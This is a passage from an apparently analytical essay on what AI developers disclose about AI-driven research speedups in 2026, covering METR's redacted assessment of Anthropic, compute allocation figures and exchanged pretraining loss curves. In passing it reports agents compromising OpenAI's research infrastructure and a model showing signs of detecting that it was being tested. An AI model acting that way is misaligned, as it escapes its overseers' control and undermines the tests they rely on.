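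A developer also can't take back a method once it is published. Rivals that adopt the method keep it and build on it, whereas a multiplier goes out of date within months. Waiting to publish is therefore valuable. Suppose publishing some evidence would raise a developer's valuation by 20, and the loss from rivals using it is equally likely to be 0 or 30. Publishing now has an expected gain of 20 − 15 = 5. If the developer waits until it knows the loss, and publishes only if there is none, the expected gain is 10. White (2026) told the Commons committee that the redactions were "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess", which is how a developer in this position would behave.

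### What METR found

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), by the news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the assessment that METR published on 5 November. According to the summary, the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. METR interviewed about 15 members of Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from METR that also lists measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that METR had restricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

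AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR compared the pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and only for well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement behind the estimate is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other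 companies' models. Newer models also get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains hard to measure.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that means 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.8. If the effects of AI and the other causes multiply, the figure would be 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's effect at 1.7. METR thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half once the extra computing power for experiments is counted separately.

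AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One METR team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its restraint is weak evidence that these redactions were reasonable.

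### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Because these labels are broad, the sorting below is a matter of judgment.

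| Withheld evidence | Closest kind of information | What a rival might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key intermediate measures | Technique information, if they cover separate stages of training | See which stage improved most and look for the method there |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Aggregate multiplier | Compare its own methods with Anthropic's |
| Details of bottlenecks | None of the three | Prepare for the same obstacles, or avoid them |
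| Forecasts | None of the three | Time its own releases and investment |

None of these labels clearly describes a method. The redacted details may well include methods, since it would be hard to explain a bottleneck in training without explaining something about the training. But if the labels are accurate, much of what Anthropic removed was measurement data, which was risky to publish because of what rivals could infer from it. The intermediate measures resemble the breakdown by research stage that led rivals to method A in the earlier copying example. METR gave no acceleration figures for individual stages of training.

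Algorithmic progress is the improvement in a model that comes from better methods instead of more computing power. An estimate of it can be a single number, such as a multiplier, and Chan and colleagues rated a similar metric, compute efficiency, as only low to moderate in sensitivity. Anthropic evidently disagreed, or its estimates were more detailed than a single number. A month later it published its pretraining loss curve, which also gives rivals an idea of how fast its methods are improving. Either the curve reveals less than METR's evidence would have, or Anthropic thought that helping the industry agree on limits was worth revealing that information.

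A multiplier, a method and an allocation of compute describe what a developer has done or is doing, whereas bottlenecks and forecasts concern what it expects to be able to do. Rivals could use a forecast without learning any method. If they knew that Anthropic expected a large improvement in the spring, they might release a model earlier or raise money before their own models looked worse by comparison. METR was able to publish its conclusion that it saw no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that the analysis behind that conclusion was redacted.

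Bot Mutiny's summary does not list compute allocation among the withheld evidence, perhaps partly because METR never got far enough to need a redaction. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

A count of redactions can miss much of what a developer withholds, because evidence left out of a document from the start never has to be redacted. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on. Yet the report relied substantially on internal evaluations, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey, and the public could not see this evidence in full.

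Anthropic also withheld an aggregate figure for a time. In its August risk report, it told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote in the private version that it was "plausible" that the overall speedup did exceed 2. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

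It is hard to see how "roughly two" would have helped a rival more than "less than two". The details also became public in November, although Anthropic had the right to redact them from METR's work. The proprietary cost of disclosing this number was probably close to zero, so something else explains the August wording.

### Credit to human research

Anthropic had faced a similar choice in April, when it described Claude Mythos Preview. The model's gains over earlier models exceeded the company's previous trend, which could have meant that AI was already speeding up its research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the gains to "factors other than AI-accelerated R&D" and concludes that the model did not cross the company's threshold of two years of progress in one year. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

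Two outside summaries of the card, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, report that Anthropic attributes the speedup to advances in human research. The card's section on training data and process identifies no such advance. It lists public and private data, synthetic data from other models, some cleaning methods and "substantial" further training, which would describe almost any large language model.

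A rival can infer from the attribution that there is something to find. Its own people might be able to repeat gains that people produced, whereas it might have needed equally good AI to repeat gains that AI produced. METR's assessment later narrowed the search a little by ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the wider acceleration. Size may still have contributed to this one model's gains, since the notes on the card describe it as a "new big base model". But a rival that reads both documents has more reason to look for a better method than a rival that reads only one.

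Proprietary costs can also make a safety argument harder to support. The threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, so Anthropic's conclusion depended on people having produced the gains. The best proof would have been an account of what those people discovered and how, but a competitor would want the same account. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic left it out because it was valuable or because it was unconvincing.

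Even if the attribution is correct, it covers only the work that went into the model. Anthropic first gave staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, so the model could have sped up research a great deal after that without affecting the April explanation.

### What a redaction reveals about the cost

In the threshold model, a developer withholds evidence when it expects to lose more by publishing than it would gain. A redaction therefore implies that the expected loss exceeded the expected gain, and that gain depends on how much the evidence would have added to what investors already believed.

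Suppose a developer is worth 80 and investors value it at 50 before any news. If a headline conclusion raises the valuation to 78, the full evidence can add only 2, so withholding it implies that the developer expects disclosure to cost more than 2. If investors distrust the headline and raise the valuation only to 60, the evidence could add 20, and withholding it implies an expected cost of more than 20.

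METR's headline alone seems to have persuaded many readers. Within a week, Lifland and colleagues had moved their forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. Mowshowitz made only minor changes, but wrote that the assessment had led many others to expect faster progress. Investors may have reacted differently from these forecasters and commentators. But if investors were equally convinced, Anthropic had little to gain from publishing the evidence, and even a small expected cost would have been enough reason to redact it.

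The terms of the assessment also made it easy to be cautious, since Anthropic could remove material without METR's agreement. An employee is more likely to get into trouble for letting a valuable method through than for removing a harmless paragraph. A company in this position will tend to remove too much, so the amount it removes is weak evidence of the average value of each item.

Safety is another possible motive. White recalls in the letter that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". A developer that wants the industry to slow down has a reason to keep methods from rivals even if it would lose no money by publishing them. The phrase "could accelerate other AI developers" fits that concern just as well as a commercial one. White also called the information "highly commercially sensitive", so Anthropic does claim a financial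 loss. But both motives lead to the same redactions, and an outsider can't measure them separately.

Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid a dispute about its own safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold of doubled progress applies only if AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic had just told prospective investors, in a share-sale filing, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it. Since the published headline was enough for that conclusion, redacting the evidence would have been a poor way to avoid the dispute. The motive better fits the August wording, "less than two", which kept the public figure below the threshold.

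The share sale may explain the missing forecasts. American law gives listed companies some protection against lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but it doesn't cover a company's first public offering. A company preparing one has reason not to publish predictions about future models, even if its rivals couldn't use them.

Byrne (2026) asked Anthropic to give the committee the full report in confidence by 11 December, and Anthropic's response would partly test these explanations. If the only danger is that rivals would read the evidence, the only risk in sharing it with the committee is a leak. A refusal would mean either that Anthropic thinks that risk is serious or that rivals are not its only worry.

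### How long a method stays secret

When a developer publishes a method, it loses only the time the method would otherwise have stayed secret. Employees who change jobs take ideas with them, and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. California, where both companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still forbids employees to take documents or use protected methods, but it is hard to prove that a researcher's hunch about which experiment to run first came from a previous employer.

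Rivals also find methods themselves. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning, but it didn't publish the full method. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a method for training a model of comparable ability. Knowing that the general approach worked may have been most of the help DeepSeek needed.

Publishing a secret method costs a developer less if rivals are likely to get it soon anyway. Suppose the method is worth 2 a month until rivals get it, and there is a 5% chance each month that a departing employee takes it to them. The secret lasts 20 months on average, so publishing it now costs 40. If there is also a 10% chance each month that rivals discover it independently, their combined chance of getting it is 14.5% a month, the secret lasts about seven months on average, and the cost falls to about 14.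 With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the disclosure threshold falls from 80 to 28.

Faster research further shortens the time a method stays secret. If rivals' own AI doubles their monthly chance of discovering it to 20%, the method stays secret for only about four months and the cost falls to about 8. Each month of lead may be worth more when research moves quickly, which would offset some of the fall in cost. Methods that depend on many internal tools also leak more slowly than a single idea, because no single employee can take everything needed to use them.

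If Anthropic redacted METR's evidence mainly to protect its methods, it should be willing to release much of that evidence once rivals have caught up, perhaps within a year or two. If it still won't discuss those methods when everyone already uses them, that would suggest one of the other motives.

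## Compute allocation: shares, totals and what outsiders can estimate

A rival that knew how a developer divides its computing power could infer which methods the developer thinks are worth paying for, but not how those methods work. Chan and colleagues rated this information as highly sensitive, yet some of it is already public.

### What a rival could learn

Chips are expensive, so a developer that moves many of them from one kind of work to another presumably has evidence that the move is worthwhile. Suppose reinforcement learning goes from 20% to 40% of a developer's research compute in six months. A rival that sees the change learns the conclusion of the developer's experiments without running them, though it still doesn't know how to do reinforcement learning better.

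How a developer divides its compute can also reveal its next training run. Suppose a developer has 1 million chips, and the share it uses for large training runs rises from 20% to 35% in March and falls back in May. A rival that sees these figures can infer a run on about 150,000 extra chips and guess at a summer release, and it might bring its own release forward. Disclosing the same figures after the model is out would do the developer almost no harm.

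A rival might also want to know how far internal AI agents have displaced other uses of compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. If agents used 2% of a fixed stock of chips and their use doubled every month, they would need 64% of it five months later, so other uses would have to shrink. A developer that cut back experiments or turned away customers to make room for agents must think they are worth it, and that is better evidence of their value than a count of agent hours.

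Different compute figures support different inferences. The share of compute that a developer gives to research shows its priorities but not the scale of its work. If two developers each use 60% of their chips for research, and one has 1.7 million chips and the other 600,000, the larger can run nearly three times as many experiments of the same size. A developer's total compute shows how large a training run it could carry out, but not whether it plans one. Changes in these figures over time are the most informative about timing.

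### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation alongside its index of AI-led work. According to IT之家, the snapshot shows how compute was divided between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July. About 6% of research compute went to safety. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training, so the share doesn't measure the company's overall effort on safety.

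The 6% figure does not break down the other 94%, so a rival can't learn from it alone how much went to pretraining, reinforcement learning or agents. It also covers a single week, which may not be typical and can't show a trend. If safety work uses 6 of a developer's 100 chips and the developer adds 50 chips for a training run, safety's share falls to 4% even though it still uses 6 chips. Anthropic expected its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on slowing down, and said it planned to have outside evaluators monitor metrics like these.

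A company can prove its compute allocation more easily than a speedup, because cloud bills and job records show how compute was used. Wheatley reports that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Investors therefore have more reason to believe an allocation figure than a speedup estimate from a staff poll.

OpenAI published changes in its compute use rather than its allocation at a single point in time. On 20 July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training, and reinforcement learning compute fell sharply. On 7 August it added restrictions on its Astra models because of preliminary evidence that they might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reported that in the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while compute for other classes rose 17.2%,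 offsetting about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI gave these figures only as relative changes, but together they determine the shares. Let *A* be the Astra-class allocation before the new restrictions and *B* the allocation to all other classes. The other classes gained 0.172*B*, which was about 85% of the 0.592*A* that Astra lost. *B* was therefore about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models had about a quarter of this compute before the restrictions and about 11% a week later, while the total fell by about 2%.

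A rival would gain little from knowing this. The figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, and they were a month old when OpenAI published them. Most Astra runs in the preceding two and a half weeks were also tests of safety and security improvements, so the quarter is a poor guide to OpenAI's normal priorities. But the calculation shows that a developer can reveal its shares by publishing only relative changes. With one absolute number, such as the number of chips used in a single training run, a rival could have worked out the totals as well.

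The Rundown AI reports that in August OpenAI estimated the overhead of safeguard monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. A rival could use that figure to budget for its own monitoring, but this would hardly threaten OpenAI.

Companies publish compute totals much more freely than shares. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade to secure up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, a week after OpenAI had pitched its own capacity to investors as an advantage over Anthropic. Companies sometimes advertise the size of a training run too. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president both said publicly that GPT-6 Astra had trained on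 more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia's chief executive added that 400,000 more were planned for what comes next. A developer that wanted to hide the scale of its next run would also need its suppliers to keep it secret.

### What outsiders can already estimate

Epoch AI gives its estimates of developers' computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount.

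| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only company that has disclosed its capacity over time measured in electrical power, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into an estimate of 1.74 million chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. As a check, it made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and got a close result of 1.64 million.

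The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had an obvious reason to make its rival look small, and Epoch AI allows for a larger error. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even bigger gap, though its chips may have been cheaper or arrived late in the year. On the other hand, one Amazon campus in Indiana, which Anthropic is thought to use alone or nearly alone, held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s. A developer that doesn't disclose its capacity may therefore leave a competitor to describe it to investors.

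Outsiders know less about how companies divide their compute than about the totals, but some estimates exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, with a larger share going to research in 2024. It also estimates that most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. It uses press reports to separate research compute from other compute in Anthropic's 2025 spending. These splits are broad and arrive months late, so they would not reveal a move from pretraining to reinforcement learning this autumn.

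More recent totals come from spending figures. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. R&D World gives Anthropic's research and development spending for the first half of 2026 as $9.74 billion. If all of it had gone on research compute, and the July week was typical, safety research would have used about $580 million of compute in those six months. The true figure was probably lower, because some of the money went on salaries.

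### How estimates change the cost of publishing

Public estimates can reduce what a developer loses by publishing a figure, because rivals may already have acted on them. Suppose a rival will order more chips if it learns that a developer has over 1.5 million, and the developer would then lose 20. If rivals know nothing, a developer with 1.6 million loses 20 by publishing its total. If there is an 80% chance that an outside estimate has already persuaded the rival to order more, the expected loss from publishing is only 4. With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the disclosure threshold falls from 40 to 8.

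But investors read the same estimates, so the developer also has less to gain by publishing. If outside estimates halve both the expected loss from disclosure, *c*, and the spread of valuations that the news could cause, *σ*, the ratio *c*/*σ* stays the same, and so does the share of developers that stay silent. Estimates encourage disclosure only if rivals learn relatively more from them than investors do. A developer still has good reason to correct estimates that are too low, but it can leave those that are too high uncorrected.

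A public estimate of one figure can also make another more harmful to disclose. If Anthropic had announced that 60% of its compute in December 2025 went to research, a rival could have multiplied that share by Epoch AI's estimate of the total and concluded that Anthropic used about 700,000 H100-equivalents for research, and almost certainly more than 400,000. Without a public estimate of the total, the rival could not have inferred the scale from the share. Outside estimates have therefore probably left companies with little to lose by publishing totals, while making current shares somewhat more revealing.

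### How much of the speedup is compute?

Tadepalli argues that AI deserves credit for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's 80%. The argument is based on the extra computing power that Anthropic would have bought to make use of faster researchers. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, but they need chips to run the tests.

Tadepalli takes the model behind Greenblatt's rule, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

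labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes the work of both people and AI. In this equation, the extra progress from one more chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and chips cost the same as before, the developer gains by adding chips until the ratio is back where it was. It therefore ends up with *K* times as much research compute, and the pace rises by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, which is *K*.

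On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI, 36% for compute and 20% for other causes, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. If the pace has doubled, AI contributed a factor of about 1.36, research compute 1.28 and everything else 1.15.

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but Tadepalli notes that research compute could still be the cause. Remarks by Anthropic's staff also fit the argument. One researcher described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code.

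The argument infers the extra compute from what a sensible developer would do, without observing it. By Barlark's account, Tadepalli concedes that each additional chip probably costs Anthropic more, since getting more chips for experiments means buying them in a tight market or taking them from customers and training. If that cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added fewer chips, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. For AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute. AI's share would also be larger if Anthropic had been slow to move its chips, but to reach 80% that way, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that implausible because labs think about this decision constantly.

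Anthropic's computing power was already growing quickly before October 2025. In the equation, a fourfold rise in research compute speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.45, or 1.87, with no help from AI. If the pace of progress was roughly steady in those years, something must have offset the growth in compute, most likely that new ideas became harder to find. In that case, only compute growth beyond the earlier trend could explain an acceleration, and outsiders can't see that trend.

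METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra research chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused both effects, and crediting it with 80% is reasonable. If the question is how much faster research would go with AI but without the extra chips, the lower figure is right. The second question is the relevant one for a law that limits research compute, and Tadepalli concludes that the argument favours such limits.

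A multiplier is hard to interpret unless you know how research compute changed. The table uses the same equation to show what a doubled pace would imply about AI if nothing else had changed.

| Research compute, compared with before | Researcher uplift needed for a doubled pace |
|---|---|
| the same | 3.5 |
| 2 times | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 1.1 |
| 4.7 times | 1.0 (no help from AI) |

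Outside estimates of total compute don't settle which row applies. If a developer's total triples while research falls from 60% of it to 40%, research compute only doubles. Tom's Hardware similarly criticised Anthropic's June article for not separating how much of the recent gain came from AI and how much from raw compute, data and human research. The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy because, as Cotra notes, acceleration from compute growth doesn't count towards the policy's threshold.

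A rival needs to know how much the leader's research compute grew to decide how to respond to its speedup. If the leader doubled its pace with four times the research compute, the rival should buy chips. If the leader doubled its pace with the same compute, its AI tools must be remarkably good, and the rival should try to find out how they work. Publishing the growth in research compute next to a multiplier would therefore reveal more than either figure alone. Investors could also see whether the speedup was cheap or expensive, so the developer with the best tools would gain the most from publishing both figures, though it would also lose the most if rivals copied its tools.

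### A standard format

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers publish their compute allocation regularly, for example every two weeks, so that outsiders can check whether a company that promises to slow down has done so. The company would log every job on its chips, including details such as its owner, chip type, code and data. AI and human reviewers would classify the jobs, the company would publish a summary, and an outside auditor would verify it.

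Their invented example assigns 64% of compute to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, 4% to other research, 2% to customer use that feeds back into training, and 7% to idle chips. "Capabilities" covers any work that makes models more capable, including safety work that does so as a side effect. Under this definition, Anthropic's 6% share for safety could well be smaller. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather count too much as capabilities work than too little, because companies would have an incentive to relabel capabilities work as something else.

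The published report would have five parts, each with different proprietary costs for a developer. The judgments in the table are estimates based on the analysis above.

| Part of the report | What a rival could learn | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shares by category | Broad priorities, and how much capacity is left for customers | Low once, higher if frequent |
| How the company made and audited the estimate | How to keep similar records | Very low |
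| Possible mistakes and the error rate | How far to trust the shares | Very low |
| Ratios for converting between types of chip | How well each chip performs for this developer, if it measured them itself | Low to moderate |
| Descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects | Safety research, and perhaps unreleased products | Moderate |

The shares are safer to publish than they look because "capabilities research" lumps together experiments, data generation, training runs and internal agents. A developer could move half its chips from experiments to a final training run, and the 64% would not change. A rival would notice a run only if the developer took chips from customers or from the idle stock. A report every two weeks would then show roughly when the run began. Publishing the shares three to six months late would remove most of that risk, but would also make them much less useful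 for checking whether a company is slowing down now.

Publishing the chip ratios does not harm the developer if they come from the manufacturers' specifications. If the developer measured them on its own work, rivals could use them to decide which chips to buy, and a supplier could learn that its chips are worth more to the developer than it charges.

The project descriptions come closest to revealing techniques. By design they exclude work that makes models more capable, which is most of what a rival would want to know about, but they may cover product development if it counts as non-capabilities research. The company would sample projects in proportion to the compute they use, so it could rarely keep a large one out of the report. A project with 5% of the non-capabilities compute has about a 79% chance of appearing in a sample of 30, and about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in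 two such reports.

The most valuable information, including the code and data behind each job, would stay in the log and go to the auditor. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) considers verification essential but public disclosure only desirable. A developer could therefore keep even its compute shares from rivals if it had to.

A developer that has slowed down may want rivals to know, in the hope that they will slow down too. If they do, publishing a low share of compute for capabilities research has a negative proprietary cost. If they instead see a chance to overtake, the cost is positive and possibly large. A published share of 20%, for example, could have either effect, depending on whether rivals were racing because they wanted to win or because they were afraid of losing.

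## Does the threshold account fit what developers did in 2026?

If proprietary costs explain what developers publish about their research speed, four predictions follow. Developers publish strong news and withhold middling news. They publish more when their valuation matters more to them, for example before a share offering. They publish a fact more readily once rivals know it, because *c* has then fallen. Outsiders think less of a developer that stays silent, since otherwise no developer would gain by incurring *c*.

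Eight disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI since June bear on these predictions.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Growth in merged code, and a staff poll |
| August | Anthropic | A statement that AI had not yet doubled its research speed |
| 6 September | OpenAI | Researchers' use of agents |
| 17 September | Anthropic | The share of research led by Claude, and a week of compute shares |
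| 5 November | Anthropic, through METR | A doubled pace of improvement, with most of the best evidence redacted |
| 18 November | OpenAI | A second report on agents, including where they fail |
| 22 November | OpenAI | Pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 |
| 4 December | Anthropic | Pretraining loss since Claude 1 |

The autumn releases came in pairs. OpenAI's first report came eleven days before Anthropic's September measurements, which Campbell (2026) reported on the 17th in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI's second report came thirteen days after METR's assessment, and Anthropic's loss curve came twelve days after OpenAI's. Only the last release was openly a reply, and work like this probably takes more than two weeks to prepare, so some of the pattern may be chance. But *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs* (Bird, 2018) describes a model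 by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer in which news from outside a firm can make voluntary disclosures cluster.

### The exchange of loss curves

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss as a common yardstick for the industry. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a first step. Kaplan summarises the proposal as a series of "common limits". Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

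OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that was not in their training data, and reported the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has when it predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, gives a log perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased November model 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the perplexity was about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for Astra.

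Most of that improvement was recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines and found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and admits that the test sample is small.

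Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded "in kind" on 4 December. The table gives some of Anthropic's figures as 机器之心 reports them, with scores on AECI, the company's index of overall capability.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 (best released model) | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
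| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These numbers can't show which company is ahead in pretraining, because scores depend on the test data and tokens used. Rivals can still compare trends, though, and including the internal models makes Anthropic's trend look much better. From Mythos Preview in April (0.250) to the November internal model, loss fell about 2.4 times as fast as it had between Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without the internal models, the chart would show only about half of that fall. The comparison with earlier models somewhat exaggerates the change, because developers have models internally before they release them, but Anthropic did not have to include the three internal models on the chart.

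Kaplan welcomed loss as a research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on AECI. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 (loss 0.876, AECI 137) before o3 (0.902 and 149), even though o3 is more capable.

The second drawback is that a developer facing a cap could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't choose models by their loss. The third is that a cap would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan suspects is more dangerous. Among four recent Claude models, the larger ones behaved better in automated alignment tests, with scores for misaligned behavior falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan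 called this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested. Anthropic would rather track loss together with overall capability, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and AI's share of AI research.

### Did reciprocity make publishing cheaper?

Exchanging information can be worth the cost if each side learns something useful. Suppose publishing a loss curve costs a developer 6, and reading its rival's curve is worth 4. If OpenAI thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would publish its own curve in return, OpenAI's expected net cost would be 6 − 2 = 4. With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, its disclosure threshold would fall from 12 to 8.

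The same reasoning doesn't apply to Anthropic, which could read OpenAI's curve whether or not it replied. Replying would still cost it 6, so it would be worthwhile only if it led to something further, such as another OpenAI curve next year or an agreement on limits that Anthropic wanted anyway.

OpenAI's curve may have lowered Anthropic's proprietary cost in a different way. It showed readers that pretraining had begun to improve quickly again after years of slow progress. If a third developer had already decided to put more into pretraining in response, Anthropic's curve would change little. Loss curves also leave out reinforcement learning and don't describe the methods that lowered the loss. So *c* was probably small for both companies compared with the cost of disclosing the evidence that METR had to leave out in November.

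The proprietary cost of publishing was not zero, at least according to OpenAI. Pachocki wrote that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Developers rarely admit a proprietary cost in the document that incurs it. In Verrecchia's model, a higher valuation justifies the cost, but Pachocki named a different benefit.

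The model can include such a benefit. Let *b* be what the developer thinks publication is worth for safety or public debate, apart from any effect on its valuation. In the even spread, the threshold is then 2(*c* − *b*). If *c* is 15, the threshold is 30 when *b* is zero and 10 when *b* is 10. If *b* is 15 or more, every developer publishes, even one with terrible news. But outsiders can't observe *b* any better than *c*, so a model with both can explain almost any disclosure after the fact.

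A few days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. The delay was a bigger sacrifice than publishing a chart, which makes a safety motive for the reply easier to believe. But the reply also showed investors a model almost seven points above Anthropic's best product, so it served both purposes. The motives will be easier to tell apart when one company's curve flattens, because a developer that publishes to impress investors should then stop, while one that publishes for the sake of common limits should continue.

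### Strong news, and some that was not

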